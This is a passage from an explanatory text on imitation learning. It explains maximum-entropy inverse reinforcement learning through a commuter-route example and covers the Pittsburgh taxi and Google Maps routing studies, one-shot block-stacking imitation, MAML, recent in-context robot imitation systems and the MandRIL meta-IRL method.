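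The guarantee applies only in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and it ensures only performance close to the demonstrator's. It also depends on the list of features. If speed is the only feature, a program that drives at 40 miles per hour on half its trips and 80 on the rest matches a driver who always does 60. The two are equally good if the true reward is proportional to speed, but not if the driver also cares about safety. When the features can only approximate the true reward, the possible loss grows with the largest error in the approximation.

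The best-known success of apprenticeship learning is the Stanford autonomous helicopter, which learned aerobatic manoeuvres such as flips and rolls from an expert pilot. Besides demonstrations, the method needs a model of the helicopter's dynamics, and the pilot's flights provided data for that too.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many policies can share the same feature expectations. Suppose the commuters also have a third road, which takes 24.5 minutes and costs £2.80. A program that always takes it matches their averages exactly, even though none of them ever uses it. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over routes that has the highest entropy among those that match the averages. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference between routes beyond what the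 averages require.

Let P(ζ) be the probability of route ζ, let f(ζ) be the totals of its features, and let f̃ be the average of those totals over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. With a multiplier θ for the first constraint and ν for the second, setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + ν = 0

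and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all routes. The multipliers θ play the part of reward weights, so θ·f(ζ) is the return of the route. Routes with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a route e, or about 2.7, times as likely.

The learner finds θ by making the recorded routes as probable as possible. The average log-probability of a demonstration is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of the feature totals under the model, so the gradient is

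f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ)

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the feature counts in the drivers' routes minus the counts the model expects. The learner increases the weight of any feature that appears more often in the drivers' routes than the model predicts, and stops when the demonstrated and expected counts match.

In the original example with two roads, drivers took the toll road on 70% of trips and the other road on 30%. Here θ = (−x, −y), and the model's odds for the toll road are exp(15x − 4y) to 1. If the learner starts with x = 0.1 and y = 0, the odds are e^1.5 to 1, so the model predicts that drivers take the toll road on 82% of trips and spend an average of 22.7 minutes and £3.27. The real averages are 24.5 minutes and £2.80. Drivers spend more time and less money than the model predicts, so the learner lowers x and raises y. It stops when 15x − 4y = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

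That is one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs of costs satisfy it. They make different predictions if the toll rises to £6.

| Cost of a minute (x) | Cost of a pound (y) | Toll road's share at £4 | Toll road's share at £6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.100 | 0.163 | 70% | 63% |
| 0.200 | 0.538 | 70% | 44% |

The reward the learner infers depends on the starting values of x and y. From x = 0.1 and y = 0, small gradient steps lead to about x = 0.059 and y = 0.011, which makes paying a pound as bad as 11 seconds of delay. From x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, they lead to values that make paying a pound worse than two and a half minutes of delay. Records from a period with a different toll would determine how drivers trade money against time. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind for demonstrations from sufficiently different environments.

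Under the behavioural model, a reward of zero no longer fits, because it would make drivers equally likely to take either road. The model uses the proportion of drivers on each road to measure how much better that road is. If every commuter took the toll road, the best fit would be an infinitely large difference in reward between the two roads.

The third road shows what can go wrong when the features are incomplete. Suppose the model includes only time and money, and the commuters still split 70 to 30 between the first two roads. The maximum-entropy solution then matches the averages perfectly but puts about 35% of trips on the third road, which nobody takes. The commuters must have some reason other than time or money to avoid that road, and no choice of x and y can represent it.

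Earlier probabilistic methods assigned probabilities turn by turn. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. A turn-by-turn model gives each first turn a probability of one half, so the two routes that share a stretch get a quarter each and the other gets half. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, but it can overcount routes that are almost identical. If the toll road divides briefly into two such branches, maximum entropy counts them as two routes, and its prediction for the toll road rises from 70% to 82% even though the costs are the same. Economists have long known a version of this problem from models of how people choose between buses and cars.

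### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their map had over 300,000 stretches of road and 900,000 possible turns. After dividing the records into about 13,000 trips, they dropped the roughly 30% that were too short, were too noisy or had too many loops. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

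Twenty-two features measured how many miles of a route fell into each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and how many turns of each kind the route had. The learner used one set of weights for all the drivers. To save time, it compared each recorded route with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives instead of every possible route.

The model's most likely route between the start and end of a test trip shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, and matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips. The corresponding figures were 72.4% and 43.1% for the fastest route according to road speeds, and 75.3% and 46.6% for max margin planning, an earlier method that looks for a reward function under which each demonstrated route scores higher than all others. Max margin planning works poorly when drivers are inconsistent, because no single reward function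 can make both the toll road and the free road the best choice for the same trip.

Since the model assigns a probability to every route, it can also infer a trip's destination from part of the route. A taxi heading west is probably not going to an address in the east, because that would be an inefficient way to get there. Bayes' theorem combines that evidence with how often drivers go to each place. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the taxi records to predict the next turn, the route and the destination.

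### Google Maps

The largest application of the idea is at Google. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward from 110 million trips and set aside another 10 million for evaluation. The trips came from a two-week period, with users' identities removed. The road network had about 200 million states, and the average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 road segments.

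Maximum-entropy IRL has to sum over all possible routes each time it updates the weights, which is slow on a map of this size. Because routes may contain loops, the number of possible routes grows with their length, and the sum is infinite if the penalty for each extra stretch is too small. Barnes and colleagues saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero. Max margin planning avoids both problems because it only has to find the best route, but it performs poorly when behaviour is noisy.

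Barnes and colleagues' method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), combines max margin planning with maximum-entropy IRL. From each point on a recorded trip, it evaluates all possible choices for the next H steps and assumes that the driver takes the highest-reward route from there. Setting H to 0 gives max margin planning, and an unlimited H gives maximum-entropy IRL. A horizon of ten steps produced the best routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest. They also divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model.

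The baseline was the route with the shortest predicted travel time after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For car trips worldwide, the share of routes that exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 16%. The relative improvement in exact matches for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24%. For cars, average overlap with the driver's route rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* describes the gain as 16–24% in the "global route match rate", but the two-wheeler figure comes from a test in selected cities because two-wheeler data was not available worldwide.

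RHIP itself accounts for little of the gain, and the richer reward model accounts for much more. In tests on nine cities, RHIP matched 50.3% of car routes, while maximum-entropy IRL with the same reward model matched 50.1%. The p-value was 0.051 for this difference and 0.122 for the corresponding two-wheeler difference, so neither is significant at the 5% level.

Barnes and colleagues report that Google Maps has used the final policy on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) still describes the work as the largest published real-world application of IRL.

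### Is a reward shorter than a policy?

Abbeel and Ng wrote that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, a few of which gave rewards. A reward function for this grid has 64 weights, while a policy must specify an action for each of 16,384 cells. Their algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than direct copying needed.

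The setup of the comparison favoured IRL, because the learner knew the dynamics exactly and its features were the regions that determined the reward. The simplest copying program acted at random in any cell where it had not seen the demonstrator. Two others chose actions by region, so they could never match the demonstrator, because the best action varies within a region.

Route planning supports the claim better. If both are stored as tables, a reward function needs one number for each state and action, while a policy needs one for each combination of state, action and destination, because the right turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. With 200 million possible destinations, the policy's table is 200 million times as long. A neural network could compress the policy, but a navigation service would still have to run it for every step of every requested route. Google can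 calculate the rewards once, store them and find each route with a fast search algorithm.

Even so, Google's best reward model was large, with 360 million parameters, most of them separate adjustments for individual links in the road network. In the nine cities, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of car routes. A learned reward that was a simple weighted sum of features, with a few thousand parameters worldwide, raised this to 45.5%, and a small neural network raised it to 46.3%. A model with an adjustable weight for every link reached 49.3%, and combining it with the neural network gave the final 50.3%. More than half of the gain therefore depended on weights that each apply to only one link.

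Mathematically, too, a reward function need not be any simpler than a policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that behaviour cloning is equivalent to a form of IRL in which the reward for an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the policy. For the commuters, the rewards would be ln 0.7 for the toll road and ln 0.3 for the free road. A maximum-entropy planner with these rewards would choose the toll road 70% of the time, as a cloned policy would. However, it could not predict the effect of a higher toll, because its reward function does not include money. Any advantage of IRL over cloning has to come from what the designer builds in, such as a map or the assumption that the reward depends on time and tolls.

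### Moving the reward somewhere else

Both route studies assume that drivers weigh delays and turns the same way wherever they are going. If they do, the weights inferred from trips to the airport also help the planner choose a route to the hospital. A cloned policy trained only on airport trips would not have these weights to guide its choice.

When Barnes and colleagues applied one region's reward model to trips in another region, it performed worse than the model trained in that second region. They interpret this as evidence of local preferences, which is plausible. It could also mean that the same feature describes different things in different places. For example, an "unpaved" road may be a well-kept gravel street in one city and a muddy track in another.

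The learned reward could also become wrong when the map changes. One road in Nottingham has a gate that is never closed, but the map wrongly marked the road as private and gave it a large penalty. Drivers used it anyway, so the model learned a large bonus that cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable where flexible posts blocked the way, and the model learned a large penalty. These adjustments improve routes while the map is wrong, but if someone corrects the Nottingham entry and leaves the bonus in place, the road's reward will be too high. Each adjustment corrects one version of the map, but the method treats it as part of what drivers want. Adversarial IRL, a later family of methods, tries to separate the reward from the dynamics so that the reward still applies when the environment changes.

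Economists have used similar models for decades to predict how people will respond to new government policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high and had varied little, so past behaviour alone could not show what lower taxes would do. The researchers estimated what car buyers wanted, then calculated the effects of different tax rates. They found that lower taxes on new cars combined with higher fuel taxes could leave most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution. A cloned policy cannot make this sort of prediction, but the prediction depends on having the right preferences and features.

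### Reasons that leave no trace in the route

A 70–30 split could mean that each commuter chooses the toll road on 70% of days, perhaps depending on the traffic, or that 70% of commuters always use it and the rest refuse to pay tolls. A single set of weights can fit both cases equally well, but making the toll road five minutes faster might attract many more trips in the first case and none in the second. Records that link each driver's trips over time would help distinguish these cases. The taxi study pooled data from its 25 drivers, and Barnes and colleagues mention personalisation only as future work.

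A driver who avoids a road may dislike it, may not know about it, or may have heard that morning that it was flooded. Ziebart and colleagues noted that their features could not explain why someone might avoid a road only during rush hour, or a steep road only in winter. The features also left out whether a taxi had a passenger, which could affect how much the driver cared about speed. Google's model used travel times estimated from past traffic, not live conditions. In Syracuse, it learned a bonus like the one in Nottingham, but for a road that really is closed sometimes. The bonus is the same every day, so the model can send drivers to the road when it is closed.

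Another complication is that Google's recordings come from people who had navigation switched on. A driver who follows the suggested route may prefer it or may just trust the app. Leaving the route shows that the suggestion didn't suit the driver, but the cause could be a road closure, a stop for petrol or a dislike of the road ahead. Barnes and colleagues filtered out trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, but acknowledge that the model will still learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

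## Stacking blocks after one demonstration

The methods described so far learn each task from scratch. Training on highway driving would not have helped ALVINN learn to park, and a driver's weights for delays and tolls would not help a robot lay a table. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a single network on many block-stacking tasks so that it could perform a new one after a single demonstration.

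In the experiment, a simulated robot arm arranges lettered cubes into towers. The layout "ab cd", for example, means A on top of B and C on top of D. Each layout is a separate task, regardless of where the cubes start. The robot receives the position of every cube relative to its gripper, and whether the gripper is open, so it does not have to interpret camera images.

Ordinary behaviour cloning on all the tasks at once would not work, because one scene allows many useful tasks, and a policy that isn't told which one to perform will average their actions (Singh, Jang and colleagues, 2020, *Scalable Multi-Task Imitation Learning with Autonomous Improvement*). If half the recordings move the arm left to cube A and half move it right to cube C, a policy trained with squared error will steer the arm between them. Duan and colleagues therefore gave the policy a demonstration *d* as an extra input.

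1. Pick a training task and two recordings of it, *d* and *d′*, in which the cubes start in different places.
2. Give the network the whole of *d* and a single observation *o* from *d′*.
3. Compare the network's predicted action with the action *a* recorded at that moment in *d′*, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

With the log loss, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | o, d)

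where the sum covers every observation and action in *d′*, for every pair of recordings of the same task. This is the cloning loss with one more input. A thousand recordings of a task provide 999,000 ordered pairs. Replaying the movements in *d* would give a high loss, because the cubes in *d′* are somewhere else. The two recordings have the final layout in common, so the network can predict the actions well only if it extracts the layout from *d*.

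### Three networks

The policy has three parts, which train together. One is the demonstration network, which processes the recording. A recording can contain thousands of time steps, so training discards 95% of them at random. For each cube at each remaining time step, the network computes a list of numbers describing the cube's position relative to the others. It uses only the recorded observations, not the actions.

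The context network compares this description with the current scene using attention, a learned way of taking a weighted average. The network gives each item a score and weights it in proportion to *e* raised to that score, so scores of 3, 0 and 0 produce weights of about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. One round of attention picks out the moments in the demonstration that correspond to the robot's current progress, and another picks out the cubes that matter next. The output has the same size regardless of the number of cubes on the table or the length of the demonstration.

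The manipulation network is a small, standard network that turns this output into a movement. It needs only the location to reach for next, not the overall layout.

Duan and colleagues examined the attention weights during a task that required six stacking moves. The weights on the demonstration peaked in about six places, one for each move, although nobody had divided the demonstration into moves. The weights on the current scene mostly concentrated on one cube at a time.

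### Training on 140 layouts, testing on 43

The researchers used 140 layouts for training and 43 others for testing, each with two to ten cubes. A hand-written program produced 1,000 recordings of each training layout. No test layout was just a training layout with the letters changed, but the cubes, the arm and the basic move were the same in both sets. For each layout, the researchers ran the policy from 100 starting positions, each time with a different demonstration.

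The success rates on the test layouts were as follows. "Final state" refers to a policy that received only the last moment of the demonstration.

| Stacking moves needed | Hand-written program | Whole demonstration, DAgger | Whole demonstration, cloning | Final state, DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 51.9% |
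| 6 | 49.4% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 35.9% |
| 7 | 46.5% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 32.0% |
| 8 | 29.0% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% |

On tasks of up to six moves, the learned policy performed about as well as the program it copied. Cloning did as well overall as DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the states the learner reaches. However, both methods used recordings in which random noise had disturbed the program's actions, and early trials indicated that cloning needed this noise to work well.

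The final state identifies the layout completely, yet the policy that saw only the final state did worse on most of the longer tasks. Duan and colleagues suggest that it struggled to decide which cube to stack first. A tower has to be built from the bottom up, and a full demonstration shows the order. On tasks with six moves, the final-state policy built a wrong layout in 4.3% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the DAgger policy that saw the whole demonstration. Most other failures were accidents, such as knocking a cube off the table.

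A policy can do better when it sees only the end of a demonstration. In a simpler experiment, a point had to move to one of up to ten landmarks. With ten landmarks and new demonstrations, a policy that saw only the final state succeeded every time. A similar policy that processed the whole path succeeded 85.9% of the time, and a plainer network 50.5%. The rest of the path contained nothing the policy needed and gave it more details to memorise.

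### What settles the meaning of a demonstration

Duan and colleagues write in their introduction that demonstrations can "unambiguously communicate essentially any manipulation task". In their conclusion, they plan to let the policy use several demonstrations in case "one demonstration does not fully resolve ambiguity in the objective". The first statement is true of their experiment, where every task is a layout and every finished layout corresponds to one task, but not of manipulation in general, as the example of the used mug in the kitchen showed.

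Suppose there are four cubes and the demonstration shows the arm putting A on B. The rule might be to always put A on B. But if A was the cube nearest the gripper and B the next nearest, the rule might be to put the nearest cube on the next nearest. The person might also want a tower at that exact spot on the table. The recording fits all of these, and which one the network follows depends on the tasks it was trained on.

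With enough data and a flexible enough network, the policy that minimises the log loss is

π(a | o, d) = Σ P(t | o, d) π_t(a | o)

where the sum runs over tasks *t*, and π_t is the demonstrator's policy for task *t*. At the start of a new attempt, the scene contains no clue about the task, so P(t | o, d) is proportional to P(d | t)P(t). The first factor measures how well the task explains the demonstration, and the second is the share of training examples that came from that task.

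Four cubes allow 12 tasks of the form "put X on Y". If these are the only training tasks and are equally common, P(t | o, d) is 1 for "put A on B". If instead half the training examples come from these 12 tasks and the other half from "put the nearest cube on the next nearest", two tasks fit the demonstration equally well. "Put A on B" makes up 1/24 of the training examples and the distance rule makes up 1/2, so the probability of "put A on B" falls to 1/13, or about 8%. Given the same demonstration, the network would now usually follow the distance rule.

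The network's design also rules out some interpretations of a demonstration, such as one in which cube A is special because of its letter. The network treats the cubes as interchangeable, so a policy trained to build a four-cube tower in only one order succeeded in 82–95% of attempts at each of the 24 possible orders.

Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, tested the effect of the training tasks. In one experiment, a simulated robot saw a single demonstration of a drawing and had to reproduce it on a board at a different angle. The researchers trained it on up to 2,000 computer-generated drawings and tested it on 50 new ones drawn by a person. For a fixed total number of demonstrations, the robot did better when they covered more drawings, with fewer demonstrations of each. Errors on new drawings kept falling until the training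 set reached about 1,000 drawings. The fully trained policy's error was 80.7% lower than that of a policy that saw only a picture of the finished drawing.

They also trained a real two-armed robot on three tasks: folding a sweater's left arm, folding its right arm, and folding it from the bottom up. The sweater always started flat, so the robot could not tell from the scene which fold to make. In 25 attempts at each task, a policy given a written instruction succeeded 24, 25 and 25 times, and a policy given a demonstration succeeded 19, 25 and 15 times. In six of its ten failures on the bottom-up fold, the policy given a demonstration neatly folded the right arm instead. In the other four, the robot's right hand began the correct fold while its left hand folded the left sleeve.

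A person watching these demonstrations would have known which fold to make. Patel and colleagues suggest that differences between recordings, such as their length and the sweater's position, kept the network from picking out the few features that separated the three tasks. So the training tasks have to include the right interpretation and also be varied enough for the network to learn which parts of a demonstration matter. In 2017 Duan and colleagues favoured demonstrations partly because software could not yet follow precise instructions. But a short instruction now works better for choosing among three familiar folds.

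### MAML: learning where to start

Duan and colleagues' network keeps the same weights when it receives a new demonstration. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, changes the weights instead. It trains the starting weights so that one or a few ordinary training steps on a new demonstration produce a good policy. *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2017) applied MAML to robots that learn from camera images.

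Each round of training has an inner update and an outer update. For a task *i* with two recordings, the inner update takes a step of size α to reduce the cloning loss on the first recording:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer update measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ᵢ on the second recording, adds up this loss over several tasks, and changes the original weights to reduce the total:

θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

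The outer gradient is with respect to θ, so it accounts for how changing the starting weights would alter the result of the inner step.

A toy case with one weight shows how the inner and outer updates work together. Suppose θ is the position at which an arm releases an object, the target is at +1 in one task and −1 in another, and the loss is the squared distance from the target. Let α = 0.25 and start at θ = 0.4. The inner step for the first task moves the weight to 0.7, leaving a loss of 0.09. The inner step for the second task moves it to −0.3, leaving a loss of 0.49. The outer gradient is 0.4, so the outer update lowers θ towards 0. At θ = 0, one inner step moves the weight halfway to either target, and the total loss after that step is 0.50, down from 0.58.

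After training, the robot needs only the inner update. A single step could fit a demonstration in several ways. If the recording shows the arm reaching for a red bowl on the left, the step might make the arm more likely to go left or to go to the red bowl. During training, the outer update tests the result on a recording with the bowl somewhere else, so it favours starting weights from which the step makes the arm go to the bowl. As in block stacking, the choice of training pairs determines what the robot learns from the demonstration.

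Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. One arm had to place an object it was already holding into one of three containers, after a single demonstration with the containers in other positions. People recorded about 1,300 training demonstrations with roughly 100 objects by steering the robot with a virtual-reality controller. In tests with 29 new objects, the robot succeeded 90% of the time.

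Two comparison policies each succeeded only 25% of the time, because they put the object on an arbitrary container. One received the final image of the demonstration, and the other processed the whole demonstration with a recurrent network, as in Duan and colleagues' work. Finn and colleagues attributed the recurrent network's poor result to the small training set. Duan and colleagues had used 140,000 recordings, so the result suggests that MAML needs less data, but not that the recurrent network is a worse method when data is plentiful.

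In a further test, the robot received only the video of the demonstration, without the arm's recorded actions. The usual inner loss needs those actions, so the researchers replaced it with Σ‖Wy + b‖², where y is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The outer update used recordings that included actions to train W and b so that reducing this new loss would improve the policy. The success rate fell to 68.33%. The videos still showed the robot's own arm, so the robot did not have to map a person's hand movements to its own.

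The new objects made this a harder test of vision than block stacking, but the task was always to put the held object in the container shown. Singh and colleagues used a wider range of simulated tasks, in which a robot given a mug and a bowl might have to push either one to the other. Their robot also practised by itself, and they reused some failed attempts as demonstrations of whatever the robot had done instead. After one demonstration, it succeeded in 32.7% of attempts at 40 new tasks of four familiar types.

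### In-context imitation in 2025 and 2026

Most recent systems follow Duan and colleagues: they keep the weights fixed and take the demonstration as an input. Researchers now call this in-context imitation, after the way language models pick up a task from examples in a prompt. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a packing robot that can already grip every part but needs a demonstration to know what order to pack them in.

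In *Instant Policy*, Vosylius and Johns (2024) avoided needing many real demonstrations by training on tasks with no purpose. Their software scattered objects in a simulator, picked random points on or near them, and moved a gripper from point to point, sometimes carrying an object. It then rearranged the objects and repeated the sequence at the corresponding points to produce several recordings of the same "pseudo-task". Training used the equivalent of about 700,000 such recordings.

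The network learns from these to follow a general convention of doing the same thing relative to the objects. The convention is somewhat biased, because Vosylius and Johns made sequences that resemble grasping and pick-and-place more common. On a standard set of 24 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 71%. Extra training on recordings closer to the test, with 20 demonstrations of each of 12 tasks, raised success on the other 12 from 64% to 82%.

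Vosylius and Johns also tested the network on objects whose shapes differed from those in the demonstrations. It succeeded in 40% of attempts after one demonstration and in 90% after four demonstrations, each with a different set of objects. It never unplugged a new charger after one or two demonstrations, but did so in seven of ten attempts after four. Seeing one charger isn't enough to tell which parts of its shape matter for unplugging it, and more demonstrations resolved this ambiguity because the objects varied.

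The Imperial College London laboratory behind Instant Policy has also succeeded with a method that involves much less learning. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours. The robot performs each task in four steps.

1. It uses a written description, such as "open oven door downward", to find stored demonstrations of the same skill.
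2. From these, it picks the one whose object best matches the current object in shape and position.
3. It estimates how the current object's position differs from the recorded one, and moves its gripper to the corresponding starting point.
4. It replays the recorded movement from there, without further corrections.

The last step closely resembles the playback of early industrial robots. The instruction identifies the skill, and the programmers decided in advance that a demonstration means "make this movement relative to the object". This works well for wiping and stirring, where small errors do little harm, but less well for plugs and keys, which need millimetre precision, and for fabric, which requires adjustments during the movement. The software sometimes missed the spout of a kettle and approached the kettle from the wrong side.

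In smaller controlled tests, this method did better with three demonstrations per task than ordinary cloning with 50. However, cloning was still improving quickly at 50 demonstrations, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake this method with enough data.

Two robotics companies reported results from much larger training sets in August 2026. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a model that trains on demonstrations paired with robot behaviour and takes a single video as its prompt. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can follow a demonstration lasting a few seconds, although the company never trained it specifically for this. A general language model may lack this ability. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a finding that one demonstration did not improve overall performance when a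 language model controlled the robot directly.

| System | What was new in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Vosylius and Johns | 16 real everyday tasks, after training almost entirely on simulated pseudo-tasks | 88.75%, with two demonstrations |
| Dreczkowski and colleagues | New positions and surroundings, for 1,000 demonstrated tasks | 78.25% |
| Dreczkowski and colleagues | New objects, for 100 tasks with the same broad skills | 68% |
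| Generalist AI | 10 short tasks that the company had not deliberately put in the training data | 59% |
| Skild AI | Tasks absent from the training data | 66% of steps |

These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests differ in difficulty and in how far they depart from training. Skild AI's figure is also for single steps, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the rest. On the same tasks, a version of the model that received written instructions scored 9%. When Skild AI varied how far the robot's scene differed from the one in the video, the model coped with moved objects and with different objects that served the same purpose. Its success dropped substantially only when half the actions had to switch to the other arm.

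Skild AI reports that its model treats a demonstration as a goal to achieve rather than a path to copy. In one video, someone watered a plant with a watering can. The robot had no can, so it used a cup of water. In another, someone filled a glass. The robot's own glass was nearly full, so the robot only topped it up. These are sensible interpretations, but how a robot does a task can matter as much as the result. Huang and colleagues note that a robot can put an object in the right place and still fail if it was supposed to hold the object by the handle.

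After brief additional training on demonstrations of putting one block into one bowl, some versions of Generalist AI's model sorted several blocks by colour, which the demonstrations had not shown. The company describes this as a form of common sense. Someone who wanted only one block moved would have to find a way to show that the others should stay where they were.

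## MandRIL: learning from other tasks how to infer a reward

Duan and colleagues' block-stacking network turns a demonstration directly into actions. Meta-IRL instead uses experience of other tasks to infer a reward function from a demonstration, which a planner can then use in new surroundings. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method of this kind, MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning). It combines maximum-entropy IRL with MAML, which trains a network's starting weights so that it can learn a new task in a few training steps.

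### Why a few demonstrations fit too many rewards

Ziebart and colleagues inferred weights for 22 chosen features from thousands of taxi trips. A robot that sees only images has no list of features, so its reward function may have to be a neural network that takes in raw pixels. A network flexible enough to represent the right reward can also represent many wrong ones that fit the same few recordings.

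Xu and colleagues studied this problem in SpriteWorld, a set of simulated navigation tasks with graphics from the game StarCraft. The agent sees a map of 400 squares from above. The map has different kinds of terrain, including dirt and grass, and contains one goal object and two obstacles. A demonstration lasts at most 15 steps, so it crosses only a small part of the map.

Suppose a recording shows the agent walking along dirt to a barracks in the top right corner. The reward might be for reaching the barracks, anything grey, or that corner. As with the mug in the kitchen, we can tell these possibilities apart only when the objects move. The recording also gives little information about an obstacle at the other end of the map, since the agent had no reason to go there anyway.

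Designers have usually dealt with this by giving the learner a short list of features. If the list contains only terrain type and the distance to each object, the learner cannot conclude that the corner itself is valuable. Xu and colleagues point out that such a list builds in strong assumptions about what matters. MandRIL is meant to learn these assumptions from demonstrations of other tasks.

### The inner and outer steps

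Let θ be the weights of the reward network and L(θ) the maximum-entropy IRL loss, which falls as the demonstrations become more probable. As in route choice, a gradient descent step raises the reward wherever the demonstrator went more often than the model predicted. With a neural network, the step also raises the reward of other squares that the network processes similarly. If the initial weights are poor, a step that raises the reward at the barracks might also raise it at everything grey, whereas with good initial weights it would mostly affect other pictures of barracks.

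MandRIL trains the starting weights as follows.

1. Pick a batch of training tasks and take a few demonstrations of each.
2. For each task, calculate the reward of every square under the current weights θ, find the maximum-entropy policy for those rewards, and work out how often it would visit each square.
3. Compare these visits with the demonstrations and take an inner step, φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ).
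4. Plan again with the adapted weights φ, and compare the result with other demonstrations of the same task that the inner step did not use.
5. Change θ to make those held-out demonstrations more probable after the inner step: θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σ L_test(φ).

For a new task, the learner starts from θ, takes some gradient steps on the new demonstrations, and gives the resulting reward function to a planner.

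The method requires known dynamics because the expected visits depend on where each action leads. It also has to plan repeatedly, because every change to the reward changes the policy and therefore the visits. A batch of 16 tasks, as in SpriteWorld, requires at least 32 rounds of planning for a single update of θ. The outer gradient must also account for how a small change in the rewards would have changed the visits in the inner step. This is manageable on a map of 400 squares but would be much harder for a robot arm with continuous movements. Xu and colleagues left unknown dynamics to future work.

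### The starting point as a prior

Xu and colleagues interpret MandRIL's starting weights as a prior over goals, which is a probability distribution that describes how likely each goal is before the learner sees the new data.

Suppose that each task has a goal *g* somewhere on a line. In earlier tasks, the goals had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A demonstration points to a position *y*, which equals the goal plus random noise with a variance of 4. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the most probable goal is the one that minimises

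(g − y)²/4 + g²/1

The first term penalises disagreement with the demonstration, and the second penalises goals far from the earlier ones. The solution is g = y/5, so a demonstration that points to 2 gives an estimate of 0.4, and one that points to 5 gives 1.0.

This correction reduces the average squared error when the true goal g is within about 2.45 of zero, as nearly 99% of goals like the earlier ones are. The error is 0.64g² + 0.16 with the prior, compared with 4 if *y* itself is the estimate. If the goal is at 5, however, the prior raises the error to about 16. More demonstrations would eventually correct the mistake. For example, 20 demonstrations that point to 5 on average give an estimate of 4.2.

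Gradient descent can produce the same estimates without an explicit prior. In the Gaussian model, the demonstration contributes the loss (g − y)²/8. One gradient step of size 0.8 on this loss, starting from g = 0, moves the estimate to y/5, as before. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that for linear models with squared error, stopping after a fixed number of steps gives the most probable answer under a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point. The width of the prior depends on the size and number of the steps and on the curvature of the loss.

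The number of steps therefore determines how much the learner relies on its earlier experience. In the example, 20 steps would move the estimate 99% of the way to *y*, which corresponds to a prior variance of about 343 instead of 1. Xu and colleagues trained MandRIL with a few inner steps but found that its performance on new tasks kept improving with up to 20 steps.

The equivalence does not hold for a neural network, because its loss is not a quadratic function of its weights. Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian interpretation "a coarse approximation" in that case. After a few steps, the network's weights are still likely to be near the starting point, but they need not be the most probable weights under any simple prior. It is also hard to tell from the starting weights which goals they favour. MandRIL returns a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty, so a user would not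 learn that the demonstration at 5 was unusual.

### How well it worked

In SpriteWorld, Xu and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 32 new ones. After adapting to demonstrations on one map, the network had to supply rewards for a second map with the same objects in different places, so a reward for reaching a fixed position, such as the top right corner, would fail.

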